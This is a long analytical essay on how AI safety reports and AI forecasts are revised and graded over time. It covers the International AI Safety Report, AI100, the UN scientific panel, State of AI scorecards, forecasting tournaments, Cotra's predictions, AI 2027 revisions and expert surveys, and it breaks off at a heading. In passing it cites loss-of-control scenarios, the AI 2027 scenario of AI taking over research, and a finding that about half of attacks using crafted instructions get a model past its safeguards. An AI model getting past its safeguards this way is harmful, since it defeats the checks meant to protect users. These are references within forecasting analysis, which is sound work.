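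The slip about engineers is a different sort of error because it concerns a finding about the present. In the text of the January 2025 edition, Bengio reported that carefully tuned AI agents performed comparably to human experts on research engineering tasks that take about eight hours. According to the caption of the chart on the same study, the agents did better when both sides had two hours or less, and the humans did better when both had eight hours or more. The 2026 edition's description of what appears to be the same benchmark matches the caption. A reader who remembers the first version could easily conclude that AI had slipped back, when only the summary had changed.

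### What went missing when the scope narrowed

The electricity claim was about 2026, but the 2026 edition no longer covers that subject. It covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes in his foreword that the scope was narrowed because careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower series would complement the work of the UN's new scientific panel.

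The tables of contents list thirteen sections on particular kinds of risk in the January 2025 risks chapter and eight in the February 2026 one. The later edition dropped the sections on bias, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, and added one on human autonomy. A footnote mentions the narrowing and gives four of the six dropped subjects as examples, omitting the research divide and market concentration. In May 2024 Bengio had singled out the "AI divide" and the environment as subjects he wanted the next edition to treat in more detail.

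Neither the decision nor the announcement was unreasonable. The later edition announces the change in its foreword and again in its introductory pages, which is more than many series do. The label "emerging risks" is harder to defend, because being "emerging" can't be what separates the harms that were kept from those that were dropped. The January 2025 edition lists scams, fake intimate images, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations among the harms that were already well established. The later edition keeps scams, fake intimate images and unreliable output as emerging risks but drops bias and privacy violations.

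Narrowing a report's scope makes it harder to learn from errors, because nobody is responsible for checking some of the old claims. Nobody writing the 2026 edition had a reason to look up the comparison with Austria and Finland. A page listing the dated claims in each dropped section, with their status on the day the writers stopped tracking them, would have prevented this.

### When only the wording changes

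Some of the most important judgements in these reports have no number or date, so readers can follow them only by comparing sentences. In May 2024 Bengio wrote that there was no strong evidence that current systems risked helping people make biological weapons. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that several developers could not exclude the possibility. These statements don't contradict each other, but the burden of proof shifted from people who thought the risk was real to people who thought it wasn't.

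The evidence had changed too. The October 2025 update describes a study in which AI models were better at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols than 94% of the experts tested. Readers therefore can't separate the real change in the world from the change of standard. A bridging comparison would work for written conclusions as well as for tests. The report could answer the 2024 question, whether there is strong evidence of a risk, using the 2026 evidence.

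A smaller change concerns scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. In the summary of the January 2025 edition, Bengio called these scenarios "hypothetical" and reported a broad consensus that current systems lacked the capabilities to bring them about. The 2026 summary keeps the point about capabilities but omits the word "hypothetical" and the mention of a consensus. Some experts may have changed their minds, or an editor may have cut the words to save space.

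Headline numbers are also hard to compare between editions. The October 2025 update reports that AI systems complete coding tasks of over two hours with a 50% success rate. According to the February 2026 page of key developments, they can reliably complete some tasks of about half an hour. The second figure is lower because it uses a success rate of 80%, but someone who read only the headlines would conclude that AI had become much worse over the winter. The February chapter on current capabilities includes both figures, so the authors clearly knew about the difference.

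In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had a published framework for managing the risks of advanced models, more than double the number a year earlier. In February 2026, they counted 12 that had published or updated one during 2025. The first figure covers all companies with a framework and the second only those active that year, so comparing them doesn't show whether more companies had adopted one. Their description of a hacking competition changed in a similar way. In October, they wrote that an AI system had found 77% of the "synthetic" flaws, which the organisers had planted. In the February summary, they wrote that an AI agent had found 77% of the flaws "present in real software". The planted flaws were in real software, so the later wording is arguably true, but it sounds considerably more alarming.

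Some judgements were right when published but soon became outdated. In May 2024, Bengio found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. About two years later, Claude Mythos Preview could complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network. That interval gives some idea of how long a judgement of this type stays true. If a report series recorded these intervals, policymakers could estimate how soon its current judgements will become outdated.

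### What the rules ask for

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the series. They call for up-to-date syntheses of the scientific literature, clear statements of where experts agree and disagree, openness about sources and interests, and no policy recommendations. The chair makes the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Governments nominate the members of the advisory panel, who can have their dissent printed. Nothing in the procedures deals with correcting errors or reviewing earlier findings, so leaving old claims alone has broken no rule.

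This gap is curious because a UK government press release said the principles were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has a formal procedure for errors. Officials wrote the 2024 procedures for the first report only and asked for a review before any further reports. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice hosts the procedures, and its change log up to July 2025 records a new list of panel members but no new procedures.

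Readers will find few corrections elsewhere. The update log on the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) has two entries, one for first publication and one for translations of the summary. The page now has a notice that the publication "was withdrawn" because it has moved to another website. The clearest correction notice in the series is for a press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Two days after issuing it, the distributor sent out a complete new version with a statement that the office had made changes and details of them at the end, as news agencies routinely expect.

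Later editions could build on the right to printed dissent by revisiting past objections. In the interim report, Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, objected that the tone was excessively negative and might suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission. The first objection is ideal to revisit because he identified a suspected bias and its direction. After two more editions, someone could go through the risks described in 2024 and count how many turned out milder than the text suggested and how many worse.

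### AI100 and its annotations

Stanford's AI100 study has a new panel write each report, which gives the writers more distance from the text they are judging and five years of outcomes to look at. The first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), covered eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, health care and entertainment. By the second, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the study's standing committee had switched to the twelve standing questions, which cover topics such as the most important advances in AI, its most pressing dangers and the prospects for more general AI. Readers therefore cannot compare the first two reports question by question. The third was to be the first report whose panel had earlier answers to the same questions.

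The 2021 report also includes annotations on the 2016 one, and the *International AI Safety Report* has no equivalent. Annotating an earlier edition is sensible and takes little effort, but its usefulness depends on how precisely the original claims were worded. The 2016 panel expected autonomous transport to become commonplace "soon". Five years later, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in only a few places. An annotator can point this out but can't mark the claim wrong, because "soon" has no date. Experts cited by Bengio and colleagues now expect the deployment of autonomous vehicles to still be limited in 2030, the year in the 2016 report's title.

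### The UN panel and a chair in common

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published only one report so far, so it has had no earlier edition to review. The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva a few days later. Its central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report's seven subject areas are much broader than those of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. They include the economy, human rights, democracy, culture and the environment, so they cover several subjects that the *Safety Report* dropped.

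The panel has promised consultations and short briefs on fast-moving issues, but its published plans do not mention a review of earlier findings or a procedure for corrections. Its next report, in May 2027, will be its first opportunity to grade itself, but the central warning will be difficult to grade. Checking whether safeguards "keep pace" with capabilities would require measuring both on a common scale, and nobody has a way to do that. The panel could choose a substitute now, such as how often attackers get past the safeguards of newly released models. The November 2025 update reports that about half of attacks that use hidden or crafted instructions to make a model ignore its safeguards succeed within ten attempts.

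Bengio co-chairs this panel with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. There is a case for having him in both roles, because he can keep the two series from duplicating each other and his note on o3 suggests that he doesn't mind admitting surprise. But the UN panel would otherwise be the obvious outside body to check the *International AI Safety Report*. If its members found a serious mistake in the report, one of their own chairs would have final authority over the faulty text.

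It also means agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2025 Bengio described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may act badly, while those who wait for proof may be too late. In July 2026 the UN panel presented a very similar problem as a main finding. The two groups may have reached the same correct idea separately, or one may have got it from the other. If the errors of two reports have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the formula for correlated forecasts gives the pair the weight of about 1.3 independent reports.

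The overlap extends beyond the chair. Much of the evidence on compute in the January 2025 edition comes from the research group Epoch AI, and two of its staff were in the writing group because few people know the subject as well. But anyone checking the 100-fold projection will probably use Epoch AI's data, so the forecast would be checked against data from the same group that supplied it and helped write the report.

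### Should a synthesis contain forecasts at all?

Many scientists would say that none of this is a synthesis report's job. The procedures ask the authors to summarise the literature, so they have done their work if they report a projection accurately, and whoever made the projection is responsible if it later fails. A large group also has trouble agreeing on a probability. Ninety-six experts who disagree about the pace of progress can all sign "slow to extremely rapid" but not "70%". The field also moves so fast that a month spent rereading the last edition leaves too little time for the next. And a published list of errors would give an excuse to any government that wanted to ignore the findings.

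This defence is weak because the report already contains forecasts. Choosing the 100-fold projection from among many in the literature and putting it in a summary for ministers was itself a judgement. The mandate also doesn't forbid checking that projection. According to the UK government, the series is meant to build a shared understanding of AI safety and "to develop that understanding over time", which is difficult to do without revisiting earlier editions.

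The need for consensus makes it hard to give a single probability, but the report could print the spread of the experts' probabilities, just as it prints their dissents. Checking is more rewarding in a fast-moving field because claims can be tested sooner. Three of the six claims in the table can be tested within two years of publication.

The 2026 report partly reflects this by bringing in outside forecasters. In one pilot study it cites, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20% that AI progress would speed up enough to fit the progress made from 2018 to 2024 into two years. Skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%. A later edition could learn from this gap if there were an agreed measure of "six years of progress" and a firm date by which to apply it. The summary has neither and refers only to "the next few years". Using outside forecasters is otherwise a reasonable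 way to divide the work, with forecasters responsible for the numbers and the report's writers for the literature, provided that someone publishes the results.

The defenders are right that a source's error differs from an author's error, and any fair review would separate the two. The electricity projection came from a source. Dropping the 40 from "40 to 100 times" was an editorial decision. The mistake about eight-hour tasks was the authors' own, and they could have caught it by comparing a paragraph with the chart next to it, without making or grading any forecasts.

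## AI forecasts graded after the fact

Some people who publish forecasts about AI later grade them. The investor Nathan Benaich has ended each annual *State of AI Report* since 2018 with predictions for the next twelve months. *The State of AI Report 2026* describes grading them every year (Benaich, 2026). Benaich and his co-authors mark each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss, with a one-line reason.

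The State of AI Report website lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 graded forecasts. The strict success rate is 33/69, or 48%. Counting each partial as half a hit raises the rate to 39.5/69, or 57%. The other nine of the 78 published forecasts are still open, so all of them are accounted for.

The way partials are counted affects the latest results much more than earlier ones. The ten forecasts from 2025 produced two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate is 20% if only hits count, 45% if partials get half credit, and 70% if partials count as hits. In earlier years, only 8 of 59 forecasts were partials. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives the reasons for all five partial grades from 2025.

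| Forecast made in 2025 | What the authors found a year later |
|---|---|
| AI agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish | Several groups reported discoveries, but there was no broad agreement on their significance |
| An attack using deepfakes or AI agents triggers the first NATO or UN emergency debate on AI security | The UN Security Council discussed AI risks, but the authors couldn't establish that an attack had led to an emergency debate |
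| A film made with significant use of AI wins major audience praise and sparks a backlash | A short film won a public vote and a cinema chain then declined to show it, but evidence of broad acclaim was lacking |
| Opposition to data centres sways some US elections in November 2026 | Opposition became a campaign issue, but the elections were still to come |
| President Trump bans state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court finds the order unconstitutional | Trump signed an order against state AI laws, but the authors found no such ruling |

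A forecast is graded "partial" when it gets the direction right but fails a specific condition. The UN forecast received this grade, but the Security Council had already discussed AI in 2023, so the condition was nearly all the forecast added and a stricter grader would have called it a miss.

The data-centre forecast had a simpler problem: the State of AI Report graded it before anyone could know the answer. The edition came out on 8 October 2026, and the elections were on 3 November. The accurate verdict would have been "not yet due", but the report listed the forecast first in *The Calls We Got Right*, a selection of its best predictions.

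### Grading and choosing one's own forecasts

The forecasters warn readers to treat their partials with suspicion because they grade themselves. Some of the hits deserve suspicion too. In 2021 they predicted that small hybrid models would match a record of 90.88% on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. The best candidate reached 89.53%, and they gave themselves a hit because it "almost matched". Under their own rules, a threshold that was approached but not crossed counts as a partial. They also predicted that year that AI systems built on a newer design, the transformer, would surpass human performance in rich game environments. They graded that a hit too, citing two systems that "make progress in this direction".

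A more troubling forecast, from 2023, was that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. According to the note beside the verdict, the authors broadened the wording to "acquires or builds" in the 2024 edition and then scored the forecast as a hit, although their stated policy is never to edit the original wording.

If those three hits are regraded as partials, the strict rate falls from 48% to 43% and the rate with half credit falls from 57% to 55%. Leniency in these cases therefore hasn't distorted the overall record much. The scorecard's best feature is its published reasons for the grades, which readers need to make this calculation.

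The authors influence the result more by choosing the forecasts than by grading them. They argue that a coin flip is the wrong baseline because most of their predictions concern unusual events. Many do, but in a few the authors predicted little change: NVIDIA would keep its dominance, global AI governance would make little progress, NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, and self-driving cars would remain mostly in development. All four were hits. The threshold for the self-driving prediction was 15 million miles driven by any one company, and the leader had driven 1.45 million.

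Excluding those four changes the strict rate only slightly, to 29/65, or 45%. The larger problem is that nobody recorded beforehand how likely each event seemed, so the hit rate can't be used to measure skill. One of the open forecasts for 2027 reads only "AGI 2027". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many competing definitions, so that forecast will be hard to grade even leniently.

The authors say most of their misses were about timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. They attribute other misses to underrating investors' enthusiasm and to choosing the right trend but the wrong company. They expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. They also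 expected Apple's research to drive AI that runs on personal devices, which it didn't.

This is a more useful account than most forecasters provide. Still, "too early" is an easy explanation for a miss, because many predictions about a growing industry eventually come true. The forecasters accept that predictions that come true after the one-year deadline should be marked down. They could test their explanation by giving two probabilities for each event, one for the next year and one for the next three. If timing is the problem, the three-year forecasts should do well.

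### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute did collect probabilities. In 2022 it held a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

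Both groups badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
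| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four events all depended on how fast language models improved, so one surprise could have produced all of them. If we treat them as a single event with the average probabilities, the results favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 2.5 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if the events were independent.

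The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant.

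Neither kind of forecaster, working individually, beat two simple baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline, but none that they beat the trend baseline.

The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The comparison covers every subject, so it doesn't show how the baselines did on AI questions alone. Still, it suggests that an assessment panel should have to show that its deliberations improve on a straight-line extrapolation of recent data.

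The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about distant catastrophes deserve more trust. They found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their estimates of the risk of disaster by 2100.

That result is weaker than it seems, because there were only 38 questions and several depended on the same surprise. Luck therefore strongly affects the rankings, and it pushes a correlation towards zero even when skill matters. So the finding is no reason to dismiss the pessimists or the optimists. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists, which depends on one man's opinion but can be checked by asking him. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

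### Metaculus and the changing direction of bias

An older set of forecasts shows how much the mix of questions affects the verdict. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, through a tournament with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023.

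A July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions had found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Prieto found no overall bias across his 69 questions, but when he separated them by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts for economic indicators were also slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

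The forecasters were too cautious on benchmark questions and too excited on questions about papers, and these errors cancelled out in the pooled result. A different mix of questions could have made the same forecasters look too cautious or too excited overall, so the change between the reviews doesn't show that anyone's judgement had changed.

Prieto also doubted whether some of the questions measured AI progress. One was about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Without those questions, the main finding would be that the forecasts for benchmarks were too low.

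The forecasters' ranges were also too narrow. When they were too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, four times as many outcomes should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. Their misses were therefore large, and Prieto didn't think an announcement just before the deadline explained any of them.

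Most of these questions resolved before, or soon after, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the record is weak evidence of how well people forecast AI now.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, graded her predictions for 2025 before making new ones. Her predictions were somewhat too high for most benchmarks and much too low for revenue. She had expected the combined annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion.

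For December 2026 she forecast $110 billion and called this roughly a fivefold increase. It is a 3.6-fold increase from $30.5 billion, and a fivefold one would have given about $150 billion. She had just learned that she had underestimated revenue, but an arithmetic error seems to have made her correction too small. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached $100 billion by July, without xAI.

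Cotra's best-known forecast concerned METR's time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate. The longest time horizon in January was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this was much too conservative.

She started from the trend since 2019, in which the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year. That implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Growth had recently looked faster, but she wasn't sure this would last, so she raised her forecast only slightly, to 24 hours. Then METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of the doublings she had expected for the whole year had apparently happened by February.

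This was apparently because the estimate was very uncertain. The best models had nearly saturated the tests, so its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also relied on other evidence, including that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Reaching 100 hours from 12 in February would require a doubling about every 3.3 months.

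It is hard to say whether the revision improved the forecast. METR has since built harder tasks, and in November 2026 it reported horizons of up to 27 hours on them for public models. That is close to the January forecast and far below the March one, but the same model might have a different horizon on different tasks. In January, Cotra noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours, and that she wasn't thinking too hard about how they would affect the result. She didn't specify how to compare horizons on the old and new tasks, so either forecast could turn out to be the better one.

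In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) reviewed ten forecasts about particular tasks. Cotra had given five tasks about an 80% chance of being within AI's abilities by the end of the year, and five harder ones about 20%. AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody had seen an AI organise a wedding for 100 guests, one of the harder tasks.

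Several other forecasts were surprisingly hard to grade. Cotra had help with the grading from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which gave different answers on whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. She leaned towards Sol's "probably not yet" and recorded the result as unclear. She had also given a 20% chance to AI writing a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. By the time she graded that forecast, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubted that they could write the papers unaided, so she said AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit". She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made the forecast in January, but hadn't said so.

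Her overall impression, which she did not base on a calculation, was that the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She decided not to raise her probabilities for more extreme events by the same proportion, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. That caution seems sensible, since she had only ten forecasts to learn from.

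### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. People don't normally grade scenarios, but this one includes enough dates and figures that they could. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to explain that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

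The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real events with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. A score of 1 means events moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The project estimates that overall quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

That figure depends heavily on how the authors averaged. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within each subject first and then across subjects, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They have good reason to prefer the lower figures, because computing power is an input and most of their uncertainty is about what it will achieve. They also reported the higher figures, so readers can disagree with that choice.

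The 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the forecasters' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path on their published graph, which contained an error. The first comparison tests the model, but a public record also has to include the second because it tests the forecast readers saw.

Critics complained that the average made the scenario look too accurate. One objection, quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, was that AI's speed-up of research and development ("uplift") had reached only 17% of what the scenario implied, while benchmarks and data-centre construction raised the average. A defender replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. Uplift is more central to the scenario than revenue but much harder to measure, and the authors had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

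They then revised their own forecasts three times in 2026:

| Date | Comparison with *AI 2027* | Change to the authors' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 65% of the predicted pace | Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August | 70–90% of the predicted pace | Slightly earlier dates, with two new forecasting methods |
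| November | AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario | All the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists reasons for the April change. The group added new models, switched to METR's revised task suite, and shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. Readers who disagree with one of these reasons can see roughly what it affected, but not how many months each contributed.

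The rise to 70–90% in August is harder to interpret. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) disclosed in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had removed old predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of these was that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85%. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. Removing a prediction like that raises the average even if nothing else has changed. Grading the same set of predictions on both dates would have shown how much of the rise was real.

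They said their biggest error was about public concern over AI, which had barely moved on the survey they used. There was also no sign that the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects, as the scenario had predicted for mid-2026, and security at the leading American companies was worse than in the scenario.

Their confidence grew in August because three ways of forecasting automated coding, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He treated the three as independent, but each was a way of setting the same requirement within one model, and he had chosen the inputs for all of them, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

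Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

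The authors responded by keeping only the model's simulated futures that matched METR's estimate and by comparing the results with several simpler extrapolations. They also looked for the fault in the model but reached no strong conclusions. METR's estimate could itself be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. The authors may therefore have changed their forecasts a lot because of an error in METR's estimate.

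All three revisions in 2026 moved the dates earlier. If forecasters fully use their evidence, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable. Three revisions would all go the same way by chance one time in four, so this is only a hint that the authors react too slowly. They moved their dates later during 2025, which counts against a habit of always expecting AI sooner.

### The errors that recur

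Across these records, forecasters most often underestimated how well AI would do on tests. The exceptions are people who followed the field closely and forecast only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

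But that group fell behind events on revenue. They expected $16 billion at the end of 2025, about half the true figure of $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was partly months out of date. Applying the growth they expected to the better figure of $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the stale baseline explains roughly 40% of the gap and underestimated growth explains the rest. *AI 2027* had a similar fault in its starting point for uplift. A wrong baseline is easier to fix than a wrong growth rate, though people who grade forecasts tend to argue about growth rates.

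Forecasters have also repeatedly made the mistake of compromising between an old trend and a faster new one. Cotra did this with the time horizon. Todd, who also forecast for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, an expert survey, found that his forecasts had often landed halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since. He had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026; the best score was 94% by September. Bengio and colleagues leaned even further towards the old trend by choosing a seven-month doubling time. Each choice was a reasonable hedge on its own, but when several forecasters hedge this way for several years and miss on the same side, they should start giving the recent trend more weight.

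Forecasters have tended to expect politics and public opinion to react to AI sooner than they did, though the evidence for this bias is thinner than the evidence about tests. The survey's respondents thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Cotra, who came third in the survey, was also too high, but her miss isn't separate evidence because it was on the same question. *State of AI* scored lowest on geopolitics and investment, at 38% each, but each score is based on only four forecasts.

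### Did grading lead to better forecasts?

*State of AI* has not improved its forecasting score. It scored 58% on its forecasts from 2018 to 2021 and 56% on those from 2022 to 2025, with half credit for partly correct forecasts. The later questions may have been harder, but nobody can adjust for that without probabilities or a baseline.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 on forecasting AI benchmark scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low, even though both groups had seen the same results. Perhaps the experts understood why they had been wrong, while the superforecasters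 treated a fast year as an exception, but two years of one contest are too little evidence to be sure.

Todd also says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected two mistakes at the end of 2025. The first was his halfway compromise between trends, and the second was treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as trivial, when on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both corrections are specific enough for another forecaster to copy. However, he is judging his own improvement over less than a year, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may now be too high.

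None of these records has a comparison group of similar forecasters who never saw their grades, so they can't show that grading caused any improvement. The forecasters might have improved simply because they had more data. Grading clearly changed what they believed and, in the better cases, identified the assumption responsible for an error. Lifland and colleagues still don't know why their model gave the November acceleration a less than 4% chance. But because they saved its August forecasts, they know that it did, and they can test each proposed fix against the same numbers.

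## Repeated expert surveys and the effect of wording

Expert surveys are harder to grade than the forecasts in the previous section because their best-known questions concern events that may be decades away. Nobody can check yet whether 2047 was a good answer. But when the answer changes from 2060 to 2047 between surveys, readers can ask whether experts changed their minds or whether different people answered a slightly different question.

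### New samples and returning panels

Survey organisers who want to track opinion can draw a new sample each time or go back to the same people. A new sample shows what the profession thinks now, including those who joined recently, but it can't show whether anybody changed their mind. If a field doubles in size and the newcomers expect human-level AI 20 years sooner than existing members do, the average predicted date will move 10 years earlier even if nobody's opinion changes.

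Going back to the same people (a panel) removes that ambiguity. It also measures change more precisely, because each person serves as their own comparison. If n people answer each time, σ is the spread of their answers and r is the correlation between a person's two answers, the standard error of the change in the average is:

- new samples: σ × √(2/n)
- same people: σ × √(2 × (1 − r)/n)

If r is 0.75, a panel of 100 measures the change as precisely as two new samples of 400 each.

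Panels have their own problems. People drop out, and those who stay may hold different views from those who leave. Regular respondents also get practice at forecasting, so they may become less like the colleagues they represent. And a panel recruited in 2016 would include nobody who entered AI research after ChatGPT was released.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four waves of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, each time inviting a new sample of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 waves and compares them with the 2016 wave.

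Some respondents, chosen at random, estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%. They don't average the years directly because a few people give enormous numbers, which would distort the mean. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the mean wait for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

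| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Conferences and journals | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap between the two dates | 75 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The forecast date for AI to do all tasks moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sample also widened in those months, from researchers who had published at two conferences to those who had published in six conferences and journals. To check whether this explained the shift, Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences, and found that their opinions were very similar to the full sample's. This bridging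 comparison makes the wider sample an unlikely explanation, although the original conferences also had new authors by then.

For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. This is puzzling, because respondents moved the date when machines can do everything 13 years earlier. Perhaps they had become more optimistic about the hardest tasks, which weren't on the list. Or a dramatic year may have changed their general impression of AI more than their expectations for particular tasks.

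The fourth wave took place in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ* that the results were "coming soon". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still presented the 2023 wave as the most recent large expert survey, so its readers got opinions that were two and a half years old.

### Two wording experiments

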